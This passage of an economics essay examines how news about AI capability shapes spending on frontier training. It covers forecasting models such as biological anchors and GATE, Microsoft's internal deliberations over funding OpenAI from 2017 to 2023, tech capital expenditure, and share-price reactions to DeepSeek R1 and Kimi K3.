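Forecasters need a figure for future spending because it helps determine how large a model developers can train. Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used the human brain to estimate how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI system. She then projected when a developer could afford it, from trends that Epoch AI lists as better algorithms, cheaper computing and a growing willingness to spend. In simplified form:

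effective computing = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Cotra expected the most expensive training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, according to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, a post that compared her assumptions with those of a forecasting tournament. Spending would then double every two years until 2040 before slowing towards a cap of 1% of GDP:

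spending in year t = $1 billion × 2^((t − 2025)/2)

In this formula, spending depends only on the date. If investors learned a year earlier that AI was more capable than they had thought, projected spending would not change unless the forecaster adjusted the inputs by hand. Shifting the curve a year earlier would raise spending by 41% at every date until growth slowed.

Actual spending has been lower than the formula predicted but has grown faster. If the amortised cost of a frontier training run grew 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million, it was about $300 million in mid-2025. This is less than a third of Cotra's figure, though it matches a more conservative estimate of hers that the post also mentions. Her formula implies growth of only 1.4-fold a year. If both trends continued, actual spending would overtake her forecast in 2028 and reach $300 billion a run, roughly 1% of current US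 GDP, in about 2033. Under her formula, spending would not reach that level until after 2040.

The starting level is uncertain because the most expensive model may not be public. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* suggested that an unreleased model might cost two to eight times as much as the most expensive released one.

### Davidson's wake-up

In Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, spending depends on demonstrated capability. Takeoff is the transition from AI that can do some human work to AI that can do nearly all of it. Investment grows at a moderate rate until AI can automate a certain fraction of work. Investors then recognize AI's economic potential, and investment grows faster until it approaches a limit set by the size of the economy.

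A simplified version shows how much timing matters. Suppose a frontier run costs $1 billion at the start of 2026, and the cost grows 1.4-fold a year before investors wake up and 2.4-fold a year afterward. A run at the start of 2030 then costs about $11 billion if they wake up at the start of 2028, and about $19 billion if they wake up a year earlier. Waking up a year earlier multiplies later spending by 2.4/1.4, or about 1.7, until spending nears its limit. The full effect would be larger, because the extra money would also produce more capable models sooner.

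This approach gives public demonstrations the most direct role of the four, but it assumes that all investors recognize AI's potential at the same time, although a laboratory's partners may recognize it years before everyone else.

The history of training costs shows no obvious acceleration in response to new information about AI. Cottier and colleagues fitted a single growth rate to the period from 2016 to 2024. That period includes the release of ChatGPT, which introduced many investors to language models. But a sudden acceleration would be hard to detect with so few frontier models, and a series of small responses could look like steady growth.

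Cotra's and Davidson's models also underestimated the annual growth of effective computing, according to a 2025 assessment by John Crox that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes. Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's data for 2020–25. The underestimate doesn't show that investors responded more strongly than the models assumed, because effective computing also grows when chips and algorithms improve.

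### GATE and perfect foresight

In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could automate the world economy, investors don't wait for a demonstration. They spend before AI creates much value because they foresee the returns from automation. More precisely, a single imaginary planner decides how the world divides its output. The planner maximises

∫ e^(−(β − g)t) × u(c(t)) dt

where c is consumption per person, u is the satisfaction it brings, β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future (5% a year by default) and g is population growth. In each year, the planner faces the constraint

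consumption + chips + hardware research + software research + other capital ≤ output

A dollar spent on chips reduces consumption today but allows larger models and more "digital workers" later. The planner starts from a world that spends $200 billion a year on AI computing and can already automate 10% of tasks. Automating every task would take a training run of about 10^36.5 effective operations, a figure based on Cotra's report.

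*GATE* uses an adjustment period of two years for computing, and a planner who tries to expand much faster faces steeply rising costs. Data on 635 chip factories support this period, since they took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region, to go from construction to production. The model thus includes the chip shortage that can cause new spending to raise prices.

Even so, Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the optimal AI investment under the model's default settings was $25 trillion in 2025, or 24% of world output. The figure is this high because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI would capture much of this if it could do all of their work. Bringing full automation forward by even a short time could therefore justify trillions of dollars of spending.

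The planner in *GATE* already knows how capability will grow, so learning about AI's potential a year earlier makes no difference to it. In an optional setting, the planner is uncertain and considers several possible futures. In one, AI eventually automates everything. In the others, progress follows the same path at first and then stops at some ceiling. Whenever AI passes a ceiling, the planner rules out that future and divides its probability among the rest in proportion to their existing probabilities.

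Suppose investors think automation could stop at 30%, 50% or 70% of tasks, or continue to 100%, and give each outcome a probability of 25%. The probability of full automation rises to 33% when AI passes 30% of tasks, to 50% when it passes 50%, and to 100% when it passes 70%. Progress that doesn't pass one of these thresholds leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a demonstration that AI can do 29% of tasks instead of 20% has no effect on them, although real investors would probably be impressed.

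With the default values, passing the 30% ceiling would take a model with at least thousands of times the effective compute of the largest one at the start of 2025. The demonstrations investors have seen so far therefore have no effect under this setting. Full automation also always happens, so investors can discover that they were too pessimistic but can't be disappointed.

Potlogea and Ho tested a version of the model with two equally likely futures, one in which automation stops at 30% and one in which it is complete. They also assumed that developers capture only part of the benefit of their research. Together, these changes cut initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, mostly because of the uncertainty. If the planner learned the truth at the start, investment would therefore rise by up to 9% of world output, or more than $9 trillion a year. If the planner learned it in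 the second year instead of the third, the rise would come a year earlier.

These figures can't be forecasts of how investors will respond to news, since even the uncertain planner invests about 75 times the $200 billion that the model starts from. Epoch AI recommends using the results only as a qualitative guide. But the effect of information depends on why actual investors spend less than GATE's planner. A persuasive demonstration could increase investment enormously if they underestimate AI, but it would do little if they are holding back because competitors would capture the profits or because they expect heavy taxes and regulation.

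Potlogea and Ho list all of these explanations, along with the possibility that investors can see mistakes in GATE that its developers can't. They don't know which is most important. One obvious candidate for such a mistake is GATE's assumption that software alone, without robots, can eventually replace human workers in every task, including physical ones. A mistake of this kind would make the planner too optimistic, so information would release less hidden demand.

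### Waiting for revenue

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes investors who pay for a somewhat larger system, deploy it, see what it earns and then decide whether to continue. This is more cautious than investing on a forecast of the whole path of automation or in response to a single threshold, and most investors do neither. Larger systems take longer to build and deploy, so investors learn the result later, which slows the growth of spending.

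Revenue makes a convenient signal for this kind of decision, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used revenue growth in its work in 2026. A simple spending rule based on revenue would be

computing budget next year = share of revenue spent on computing × revenue this year + new outside funding

Suppose a laboratory earns $20 billion this year, its revenue triples annually, and it spends half of each year's revenue on computing the next year. Without outside funding, its computing budget next year is $10 billion. If customers had discovered the product a year earlier, revenue this year would be $60 billion and next year's budget would be $30 billion. But if only investors learn about the laboratory's capabilities earlier, its revenue stays the same, and its budget rises only if they provide the extra money. A public demonstration could therefore affect spending by attracting customers,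 even if every large investor already knew the results.

Anthropic's accounts fit this rule better in 2026 than before. The company spent about six times its revenue on computing in 2024, but about 57% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Investors paid for most of the earlier computing, so they must have based their decisions on what they expected models to earn later.

The rule works less well for later years, because Anthropic's computing contracts will cost more per year, on average, than its current annual revenue. A forecast based on current revenue would get Anthropic's 2026 computing bill roughly right but miss the commitments that determine how many chips it will have in 2028.

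## Microsoft and Google from the Dota 2 match to ChatGPT, 2017 to 2024

Anyone who models AI spending has to guess how funders react to news. Two lawsuits have made public some of what Microsoft's executives wrote to each other while deciding whether to fund OpenAI. One is Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft over OpenAI's change from a charity into a business. Musk co-founded OpenAI and donated about $40 million to it. The other is the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google, which made an important email public.

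GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the documents, warned that Musk's exhibits are a partial record that his side selected to support its claims. The verdict doesn't settle whose version of events is right, because the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, according to The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026). Still, most of the emails predate the decisions they discuss, and the people who wrote them were trying to persuade colleagues rather than the public.

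### The Dota 2 request

On 11 August 2017 an OpenAI program beat a professional player at Dota 2, a video game, in front of a large audience. Microsoft already knew about the project. OpenAI was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, under a 2016 deal, and in June 2017 Musk had asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia chips to continue the work.

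Nadella congratulated Altman on the day of the match. Altman soon replied and proposed a partnership on the next phase, in which teams of five would play each other. This phase would need about $300 million of computing at Azure's list prices, and OpenAI could pay for only some of it. Altman thought the result would be "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI", according to emails quoted in PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*.

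Microsoft was already losing money on OpenAI. Under the 2016 deal, it had sold $60 million of computing for $10 million and expected to lose $15 million over three years, but OpenAI was using up its allowance in half that time. Windows Central reported that Jason Zander, who ran Azure, told Nadella the new deal would have to bring in at least $500 million in extra revenue that Microsoft couldn't get more efficiently another way. When his team calculated that Microsoft would instead lose about $150 million, he called the deal "a non-starter". Altman offered to share OpenAI's technology with Microsoft's Xbox games business, which was interested but wouldn't pay for the $35–50 million of computing he wanted in return. OpenAI took the Dota 2 project to Google.

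Microsoft judged the deal mostly as advertising. Zander said he would accept a loss that was "reasonable to think of as a marketing expense", and an internal presentation from 2016 had listed a "halo effect" for Azure among the benefits of working with OpenAI. The match could raise p, the chance in the threshold rule that the next phase would succeed. But if the publicity from a success was worth less than $150 million to Microsoft, the deal didn't justify a loss of that size even at p = 1. Some of Microsoft's marketing staff doubted that the company wanted this publicity, because they thought Nadella was against promoting "machines beating humans".

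The Dota 2 project had more influence on OpenAI's own plans. OpenAI says that progress on the game showed it would need far more computing than it had imagined, and has published a selection of emails to support its side of the dispute. In July 2017, a month before the match, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially. He thought OpenAI could eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, with less than $10 billion of hardware. A charity was unlikely to raise that much from donations, so OpenAI began to consider a structure that could attract investors. The project therefore probably affected later funding through what OpenAI learned in private, before the public match.

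### The doubts of January 2018

Microsoft's executives discussed OpenAI again in January 2018. Nadella wrote that he couldn't tell what research it was doing or how that research would help Microsoft, according to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026). He had heard that Musk was telling people OpenAI was close to a breakthrough in AGI.

His colleagues didn't believe it. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical" and complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, who led AI research, had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and seen no sign of an imminent breakthrough. Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft scientist, had suggested to OpenAI that it work on helping people instead of beating them, and sensed little interest.

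These people had much better access to OpenAI than the public did, and that access made them less willing to pay, although private information is often assumed to make partners more confident than outsiders. Microsoft's knowledge of OpenAI was also limited. Shum's impression was a year old, and as Nadella pointed out, Microsoft learned nothing from renting out hardware that it could use in its own work.

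The main argument for paying was the fear that OpenAI would move to Amazon, which had supplied its computing before Microsoft did. Scott worried that OpenAI would "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and criticise Azure on the way out. In Zander's worst case, OpenAI would then produce "some big new innovation" and share it with Amazon. He thought Microsoft should walk away only if it was convinced that OpenAI would create nothing of unique value to its cloud partner.

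The simple threshold rule omits this cost of staying out. Suppose Microsoft saw a 5% chance that OpenAI would give Amazon an innovation that cost Azure $1 billion. The expected loss would be $50 million, too little to justify giving up $150 million. At 15% the deal would break even. The executives evidently put the chance closer to 5%, because Brett Tanzer, the manager who dealt with OpenAI, told Altman that he was struggling to find anyone at Microsoft to sponsor a bigger deal. By March, as Scott later testified, OpenAI had left Azure, though for Google instead of Amazon.

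### BERT and the first $1 billion

In October 2018 Google published BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, and soon released the code and trained parameters. Microsoft tried to train the larger version, BERT-large, for itself.

Scott described what happened in an email to Nadella and Microsoft's co-founder, Bill Gates, on 12 June 2019, in an exchange titled *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019). Microsoft had the template for the model, but its infrastructure "wasn't up to the task" and training took about six months. Google had already had BERT for at least six months before that, so by the time Microsoft could train a model with 340 million parameters, Google had had a year to put BERT into its products and start on larger models.

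The results were already visible in Google's products. Microsoft tracked how well rival search engines answered questions, and one of Google's scores had just risen by 10 percentage points because of models like BERT. Scott also found Gmail's sentence completions "scarily good". Microsoft's deep learning teams were very small, and he thought the company was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

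Scott said he had been wrong to be "highly dismissive" when OpenAI and Google's laboratories competed to produce the most impressive game-playing system. He changed his mind when they used the infrastructure they had built for games to train language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy. The Dota 2 match was useful evidence that OpenAI could run training on a large scale, but Microsoft's executives had paid more attention to the game.

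Google's publication of BERT seems to have influenced Microsoft indirectly. The paper showed anyone who read it that the method worked, but Microsoft learned how far behind it was only by trying to reproduce the model. A company without the staff or computers to try would have learned much less from the paper. If Google had kept BERT secret, Microsoft would presumably still have noticed that Google's search results had improved, but would have had less idea why.

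Nadella replied the same day, copying Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, that the email explained "why I want us to do this". ITPro's *Internal emails reveal the fear that prompted Microsoft's OpenAI investment* treated it as speculation that "this" meant investing in OpenAI. Confino (2024) recounted in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* that the email, most of which is redacted, became public through the Google antitrust case. It therefore wasn't written or selected to explain the OpenAI deal to a court.

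A memo to Microsoft's board makes that reading much more likely. In June 2019 Scott and Hood asked the board to approve investing $1 billion in OpenAI, according to GeekWire. Scott warned that Google had used its training infrastructure to get ahead and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" the results. He added that Microsoft lacked the experience and talent to build its own programme without much delay and risk. The board agreed, and the companies announced the deal in July.

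Nadella's wording suggests that he already wanted the investment when he read Scott's email. Altman had described OpenAI's fundraising to Scott over dinner in late 2018, and Microsoft had then begun examining the company. BERT may therefore have strengthened the case for a deal already under discussion. It probably mattered most in persuading the board, since Microsoft's difficulty in catching up was central to the memo.

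### Other explanations for the 2019 deal

OpenAI's offer had also changed by 2019. In 2017 Altman had asked for a very large discount on behalf of a charity in which nobody could buy a stake. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary with a limit on investors' returns to raise money for computing and staff, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. For its $1 billion, Microsoft got a share of the profits up to the limit, exclusive rights to supply cloud computing, a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and an option to invest a second billion. It had also contributed 85% of the investors' money, which gave it an effective veto over major decisions.

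These terms might have changed Microsoft's decision even if its opinion of OpenAI had stayed the same. Suppose Microsoft had always thought that OpenAI had a 10% chance of major commercial success. In 2017, Microsoft would have gained little from that success apart from publicity. If a $1 billion investment in 2019 could return $20 billion, a 5% chance of success would have justified it. But the new structure was open to other investors too, so it better explains why Microsoft was able to invest than why it wanted to.

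The next explanation is revenue from Azure. Fortune (2019) reported that OpenAI agreed to train and run its software on Azure and made Microsoft its preferred partner for selling that software. On 14 July 2019, Hood wrote that the limit on profits was larger than the value of 90% of public companies, so she didn't find it very constraining. She expected the revenue from Azure to far exceed the return on the investment itself if OpenAI succeeded.

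But expected revenue had not persuaded Microsoft in 2017. One difference by 2019 was that Microsoft also wanted a demanding customer. Scott argued that Azure needed a "frontier AI workload" to show the company what infrastructure to build. Google had such workloads in its own laboratories. Microsoft had little reason to fund one until it discovered, with BERT, how much it needed to learn about infrastructure. The revenue explanation therefore depends partly on the Google one.

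Another reason, Nadella testified, was that he and Scott had concluded that OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than other approaches. The public had some of the same evidence, because OpenAI had announced GPT-2, which could write several coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. But Nadella testified after these models had made OpenAI famous, so he may have remembered believing in them more than he did. Gates, who also received Scott's email, wanted Microsoft to develop AI itself. In the public parts of the email, Scott mentions language models mainly as proof that rivals had better infrastructure.

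The fear of falling behind Google is the best documented of these explanations, because it appears in both the email and the board memo. The new structure was probably just as necessary, since without it Microsoft would have been considering another gift.

The investment soon paid for frontier training. Within six months the two companies had built a supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Whether GPT-3 would have existed without Microsoft is less clear. Nadella told the court that nobody else had been willing to fund OpenAI. But OpenAI had been raising $500 million from other investors in late 2018, and Microsoft's executives had expected Amazon to welcome OpenAI. Another funder might well have paid for a similar model, perhaps later or on a smaller scale.

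### The $10 billion and ChatGPT

Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in March 2021, and didn't disclose this until January 2023. Anyone who dated its investments by their announcements would have placed this one just after the launch of ChatGPT, when Microsoft had in fact committed the money 20 months before the launch. The $10 billion investment that it announced in January 2023 raises the same problem:

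| Date | Event | Public at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Nadella writes about the risk of depending on OpenAI as Microsoft prepares to invest | No |
| Summer 2022 | Microsoft and OpenAI begin negotiations | No |
| September 2022 | OpenAI shows Gates a model that excels in a biology exam | No |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Yes |
| January 2023 | Microsoft announces the investment | Yes |

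In the April email, which GeekWire reported from the trial, Nadella wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft for its personal computers' software in the 1980s, and Microsoft had ended up with the more valuable business. So Nadella was taking OpenAI's commercial potential seriously more than seven months before ChatGPT was released.

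Microsoft also wanted proof of demand. Mira Murati, then a vice-president at OpenAI, testified that Altman had told her it was important to reach $100 million of revenue in 2022 to keep Microsoft investing. According to her notes from the time, the next investment could be as much as $10 billion. The revenue target was only 1% of that amount, so Microsoft was probably using it to check that customers would buy OpenAI's products at all. OpenAI responded by hiring more sales staff and building up its business with companies.

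Gates saw evidence of capability instead. He had met OpenAI's team regularly since 2016, and in mid-2022 he challenged it to build a model that, without specific training on the questions, could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American school students take for university credit. In *The Age of AI has Begun*, an essay reprinted by SHRM, he recalled that he chose biology because the exam requires critical thinking as well as facts, and that he expected the task to take two or three years.

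In September, Gates watched OpenAI's model answer 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly and write outstanding answers to six open-ended ones, according to the extract in Zee News. He thought he had seen the most important advance in technology since the graphical user interface. The public learned about the test in March 2023.

Gates changed his mind after opposing the first investment, but too late to have prompted the second. He had left Microsoft's board in 2020, and the reported exhibits don't show how much his reaction mattered. Nadella told *Wired* in 2023 that he first saw the model that became GPT-4 in the summer of 2022. ChatGPT later launched with a weaker model from the GPT-3.5 series, so Microsoft can't have learned much from it about what OpenAI's systems could do.

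ChatGPT showed how many people wanted to use language models. It reached 100 million users within two months. Around the end of January 2023, Altman told Nadella that OpenAI had 6 million daily users, the most its computers could serve, and that it had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up.

ChatGPT's popularity didn't obviously increase Microsoft's investment, because $10 billion was already under discussion during 2022. It may have made the deal more certain or improved OpenAI's terms. A failed launch might have delayed the money, because Microsoft was paying close attention to revenue. The available exhibits don't show what Microsoft would have done in that case.

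Microsoft's own forecast allows a rough application of the threshold rule. In January 2023 its president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo that projected a $92 billion return on a total investment of $13 billion, a figure that Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) described as a target. If the alternative was to lose everything, the investment was worthwhile at any chance of success above 13/92, or about 14%. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero. If that meant even odds, the expected return was $46 billion, more than three times the cost. Microsoft could therefore have been much less optimistic and still invested. (The calculation ignores the years of waiting, and about $3 billion of the money was already committed.)

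Microsoft's investment in OpenAI partly moved frontier training from one organisation to another instead of adding to the total. Nadella called the investment a "one-way door" because Microsoft couldn't build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself. It had to take scarce computing away from its own AI teams.

The $13 billion for shares was also at most about an eighth of what Microsoft eventually spent on OpenAI. Michael Wetter, who led Microsoft's corporate development, testified in May 2026 that its total spending related to OpenAI, including infrastructure and hosting, would exceed $100 billion by the end of June.

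### Google's "code red"

In December 2022 *The New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Google's executives knew that such a program was possible. In 2017 the company's researchers had invented the transformer, the neural network design behind both BERT and ChatGPT. Google had announced its own conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not released it widely. Anthropic had also held back a chatbot in 2022.

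Google mainly learned that the public liked chatbots despite their mistakes and that a rival was willing to offer one. This threatened Google's search advertising, which produced most of its profit, so not offering a chatbot could now cost it a lot of money.

Google reacted quickly with the people and computers it already had. In February 2023 it announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. In April it merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and the London-based DeepMind, into Google DeepMind. The two laboratories had trained separate large language models, but Google DeepMind concentrated on a single family, Gemini, which it released in December.

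Alphabet's total capital expenditure rose by only about 2% in 2023. On 2 February that year, two months after ChatGPT's launch, the company had told investors that this spending would be roughly the same as in 2022, with more for servers and data centres and less for offices.

Google may have increased its spending on frontier training even though Alphabet's total investment was flat. The higher of the two cost estimates for the final training run of Gemini 1.0 Ultra is only 0.6% of what Alphabet invested in 2023, so Google could have made its largest run several times bigger without any visible change in its accounts. One way to do so was to merge two laboratories that had been competing for the same chips.

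### Capital expenditure from 2022 to 2024

The four companies' filings show when the larger increase in spending came. These figures are cash purchases of property and equipment, in billions of dollars. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its figures here are the sums of four quarters, to match the others' calendar years:

| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 63.6 | 52.7 | 83.0 |
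| Alphabet | 31.5 | 32.3 | 52.5 |
| Meta | 31.4 | 27.3 | 37.3 |
| Microsoft | 24.8 | 35.2 | 55.6 |
| Total | 151 | 147 | 228 |

The total fell by about 3% in the year after ChatGPT's release and rose by 55% the following year. The fall in 2023 is weak evidence about AI spending. Amazon's total includes warehouses and delivery vehicles, which it was cutting back after expanding rapidly during the pandemic, and Alphabet had bought several large office buildings in early 2022. Both companies could have spent more on computing in 2023 while their totals stayed flat or fell.

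Meta decided to spend more on AI before ChatGPT appeared, and it reduced its total planned spending after the chatbot had become famous. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, Meta forecast capital expenditure of $34–39 billion for 2023 and said that AI accounted for nearly all of the growth. It wanted the computing largely to choose what users saw on Facebook and Instagram. In February 2023, it cut the forecast to $30–33 billion, partly because it was switching to a cheaper data centre design that could also handle AI.

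Microsoft was the first of the four to show a clear increase. Its spending was $6.3 billion in the last quarter of 2022 and $6.6 billion in the first quarter of 2023, then rose to $8.9 billion in the second. It had warned investors in April to expect a rise because of AI infrastructure for Azure. Alphabet's quarterly spending first exceeded $10 billion at the end of 2023, when it reached $11.0 billion, 45% more than a year earlier.

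Some of Microsoft's early increase probably came from orders placed before ChatGPT's release. If hyperscalers order computing 12 to 18 months ahead, as Anthropic does, decisions made in December 2022 would mostly have affected spending between December 2023 and mid-2024. The surge in 2024 fits this delay well, but it also fits a response to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. GPT-4 was a much larger advance in capability than ChatGPT. Because the two releases were less than four months apart, annual or even quarterly accounts can't separate the effect of customer demand from that of better models.

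The companies' statements to investors in 2024 give a little evidence of why they spent. Microsoft said in April that customers' demand for AI was somewhat higher than its available capacity. Alphabet and Meta relied more on the risk of falling behind. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said in July that investing too little was a far greater risk than investing too much. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the same month that he would rather build capacity before it was needed than too late. Meta had no cloud customers, and it gave away the parameters of its Llama models, so sales of AI can't have been its main reason for spending. Fear of a rival's lead seems a better explanation, as it was for Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI.

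Demand from Microsoft's customers partly reflected investment in frontier training. OpenAI, one of Azure's largest AI customers, used the service to train models as well as to serve the public, and paid partly with money that Microsoft had invested. Wetter testified that Microsoft had earned about $9.5 billion in direct revenue from the partnership by March 2025, less than the $13 billion it had committed to OpenAI.

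## DeepSeek R1, Kimi K3 and share prices after model releases

Share prices respond to news much faster than quarterly accounts do, so economists have used them to measure how investors react to particular AI models. The best-known case is from January 2025, when Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value in one day after the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable model.

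### What an event study measures

In an event study, the economist first looks at how closely a share followed the market over an earlier period, often about 100 trading days. This gives the return to expect on the day of the news, which the economist subtracts from the actual one:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is the share's usual sensitivity to the market and α is its usual drift. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

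On 27 January 2025, Nvidia fell 17.0% and the Nasdaq 100 index fell 3.0%. If Nvidia usually moved 1.8 times as much as the index, and α was close to zero, its expected return was −5.4% and its abnormal return was −11.6%. The abnormal return probably understates the effect of the news. Nvidia makes up a large part of the index and the same news hurt other companies in it, so subtracting the expected return also subtracts some of the effect.

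The method measures only how prices react to surprises. If investors already expect a model to be good, its release won't move prices, however important the model is. The economist also has to know when investors learned the news and find a window in which little else happened. A large sample of companies doesn't solve this problem, because other events on the same day can affect all of them at once.

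### Two Chinese models

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone could download its parameters and run it. R1 was about as good as OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and science. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (fragments of words) for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese laboratory, introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. K3 was also close to the best models of its time. At $15 per million tokens, it cost half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but much more than some slightly weaker models. K3 used a lot of tokens to reach an answer, so running a standard set of tests on it cost only 29% less than on GPT-5.6 Sol.

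Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared how share prices moved around the two releases:

| Share or index | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (chip makers) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
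| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | not listed | −35.1% |

The returns run from the close on the first day of each window to the close on the last, so the R1 window covers one trading day, Monday 27 January, and the K3 window covers two.

The S&P 500 fell by the same amount after both releases, but the losses among large American companies were more evenly spread in July 2026 than in January 2025. Nusca (2025) reported that Nvidia lost roughly $600 billion in January 2025, which implies that the company had been worth about $3.5 trillion, or nearly 7% of the index. Its fall alone therefore took more than one percentage point off the S&P 500.

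Taboga interprets R1 as news about cost. If a laboratory could train and run a leading model for a fraction of the usual cost, investors had overestimated how many chips the industry would buy. The share price changes fit this interpretation well. Bisnow, which covers commercial property, reported that shares in two data centre landlords, Digital Realty and Equinix, fell 8.7% and 4.3%. It also reported that one analyst attributed the falls to fears that big technology companies would rethink their spending. Shares in Meta, which buys AI chips but doesn't rent them out, rose.

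K3 offered no comparable saving, and Taboga interprets its release as news that customers had another good supplier at existing prices. Laboratories that sold similar models and had little other business had the most to lose. Zhipu had offered the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 appeared. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also train open-weight models, but they can use them in their own shops, phones, cloud services or social networks, and none of their share prices fell by more than 1.3%.

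R1 suggested that the cost of training, C in the threshold rule, was lower, which should make more investors willing to pay for it. K3 instead suggested a smaller payoff, V, at least for laboratories like Zhipu. If a new competitor cuts a $100 billion payoff by 35%, a $10 billion training run needs about a 15% chance of success to be worth funding, up from 10%.

Other events may have caused some of these price changes. Companies were reporting earnings during both windows. In July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip makers generally, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Taboga reports raw returns instead of abnormal ones and didn't try to remove these effects, so his figures are descriptive. He points out that the effects could have hidden part of the reaction as easily as exaggerated it. In the K3 window, chip makers' losses are the hardest to attribute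 to the model and Zhipu's are the easiest. The war and the revaluation of chip makers don't explain why Zhipu lost a third of its value while Alibaba barely moved.

Investors were slow to react to R1. DeepSeek had published the low training cost of R1's base model in a December 2024 paper, and R1 had been available for a week before Nvidia's shares fell sharply. According to Taboga, prices moved after outside analyses and data on R1's popularity had circulated. An economist who dated the news by its publication would therefore have found almost no effect. Investors then partly changed their minds. Morningstar's *DeepSeek revelation hits US chip stocks, ASX data centres and uranium* reported that American chip shares rallied the next day, and Confino (2025), in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*, found that many on Wall Street thought the market had overreacted.

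### How cheap was R1?

DeepSeek reported that the computing for its base model, V3, cost $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek then turned V3 into R1 through reinforcement learning, a further stage of training in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for good answers. A later peer-reviewed account put the computing for that stage at about $294,000, which brings the total to about $5.9 million. Stanford's estimate for GPT-4, which also uses rental prices, is 13 times as high.

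Much of that difference came from ordinary progress. If the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every 7 to 12 months, matching GPT-4 should have become 3 to 8 times cheaper in the 21 months between its release and V3's. DeepSeek did better than this, and V3 was also a better model than the original GPT-4. Still, an investor who knew the trend would have been much less surprised than one who just compared $6 million with $79 million.

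The $5.576 million also excludes earlier research and experiments. If DeepSeek's experiments took the usual share of computing, V3's whole development cost between $7 million and $22 million. A newcomer without any machines would have needed more, because the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used to train V3 would have cost about $100 million to buy, at $50,000 each including servers and networking.

DeepSeek reported most of these figures itself, and Taboga notes that later analyses, including one by the research firm SemiAnalysis, raised doubts about them. A company can also sell below cost to win customers, so R1's low price isn't independent proof of low costs. Taboga adds that engineering skill, commercial strategy and Chinese state support are hard to separate with the available information. But anyone with enough chips could run R1 and measure the cost, so investors had better evidence that it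 was cheap to run than that it was cheap to train.

### Spending after R1

The companies that buy the most chips did not cut their spending plans. On 24 January 2025, the last trading day before the sell-off, Meta said it would invest $60–65 billion that year, and it repeated the forecast the following week. Microsoft kept its plan to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in the year to June. In early February, Alphabet forecast $75 billion, up from $52.5 billion in 2024, and Amazon indicated about $100 billion, up from $83 billion.

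These announcements are weak evidence, because the companies had probably settled most of their plans before they had time to study R1. Their forecasts from October 2025, nine months after R1's release, are more informative. Meta then expected to spend $70–72 billion, Alphabet $91–93 billion and Amazon about $125 billion. All three forecasts were higher than those the companies had given in the week or two after the sell-off.

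Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to Taboga. In January 2025 Nvidia was keeping a little over half of its revenue as profit, so a $600 billion fall in its value implied roughly $1 trillion less in future sales. No such shortfall had begun to appear a year later.

One explanation is that cheaper AI increased demand. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal. This explanation requires total spending to rise, so if tokens become 10 times cheaper, customers have to buy more than 10 times as many.

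Taboga supports the explanation with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of AI models:

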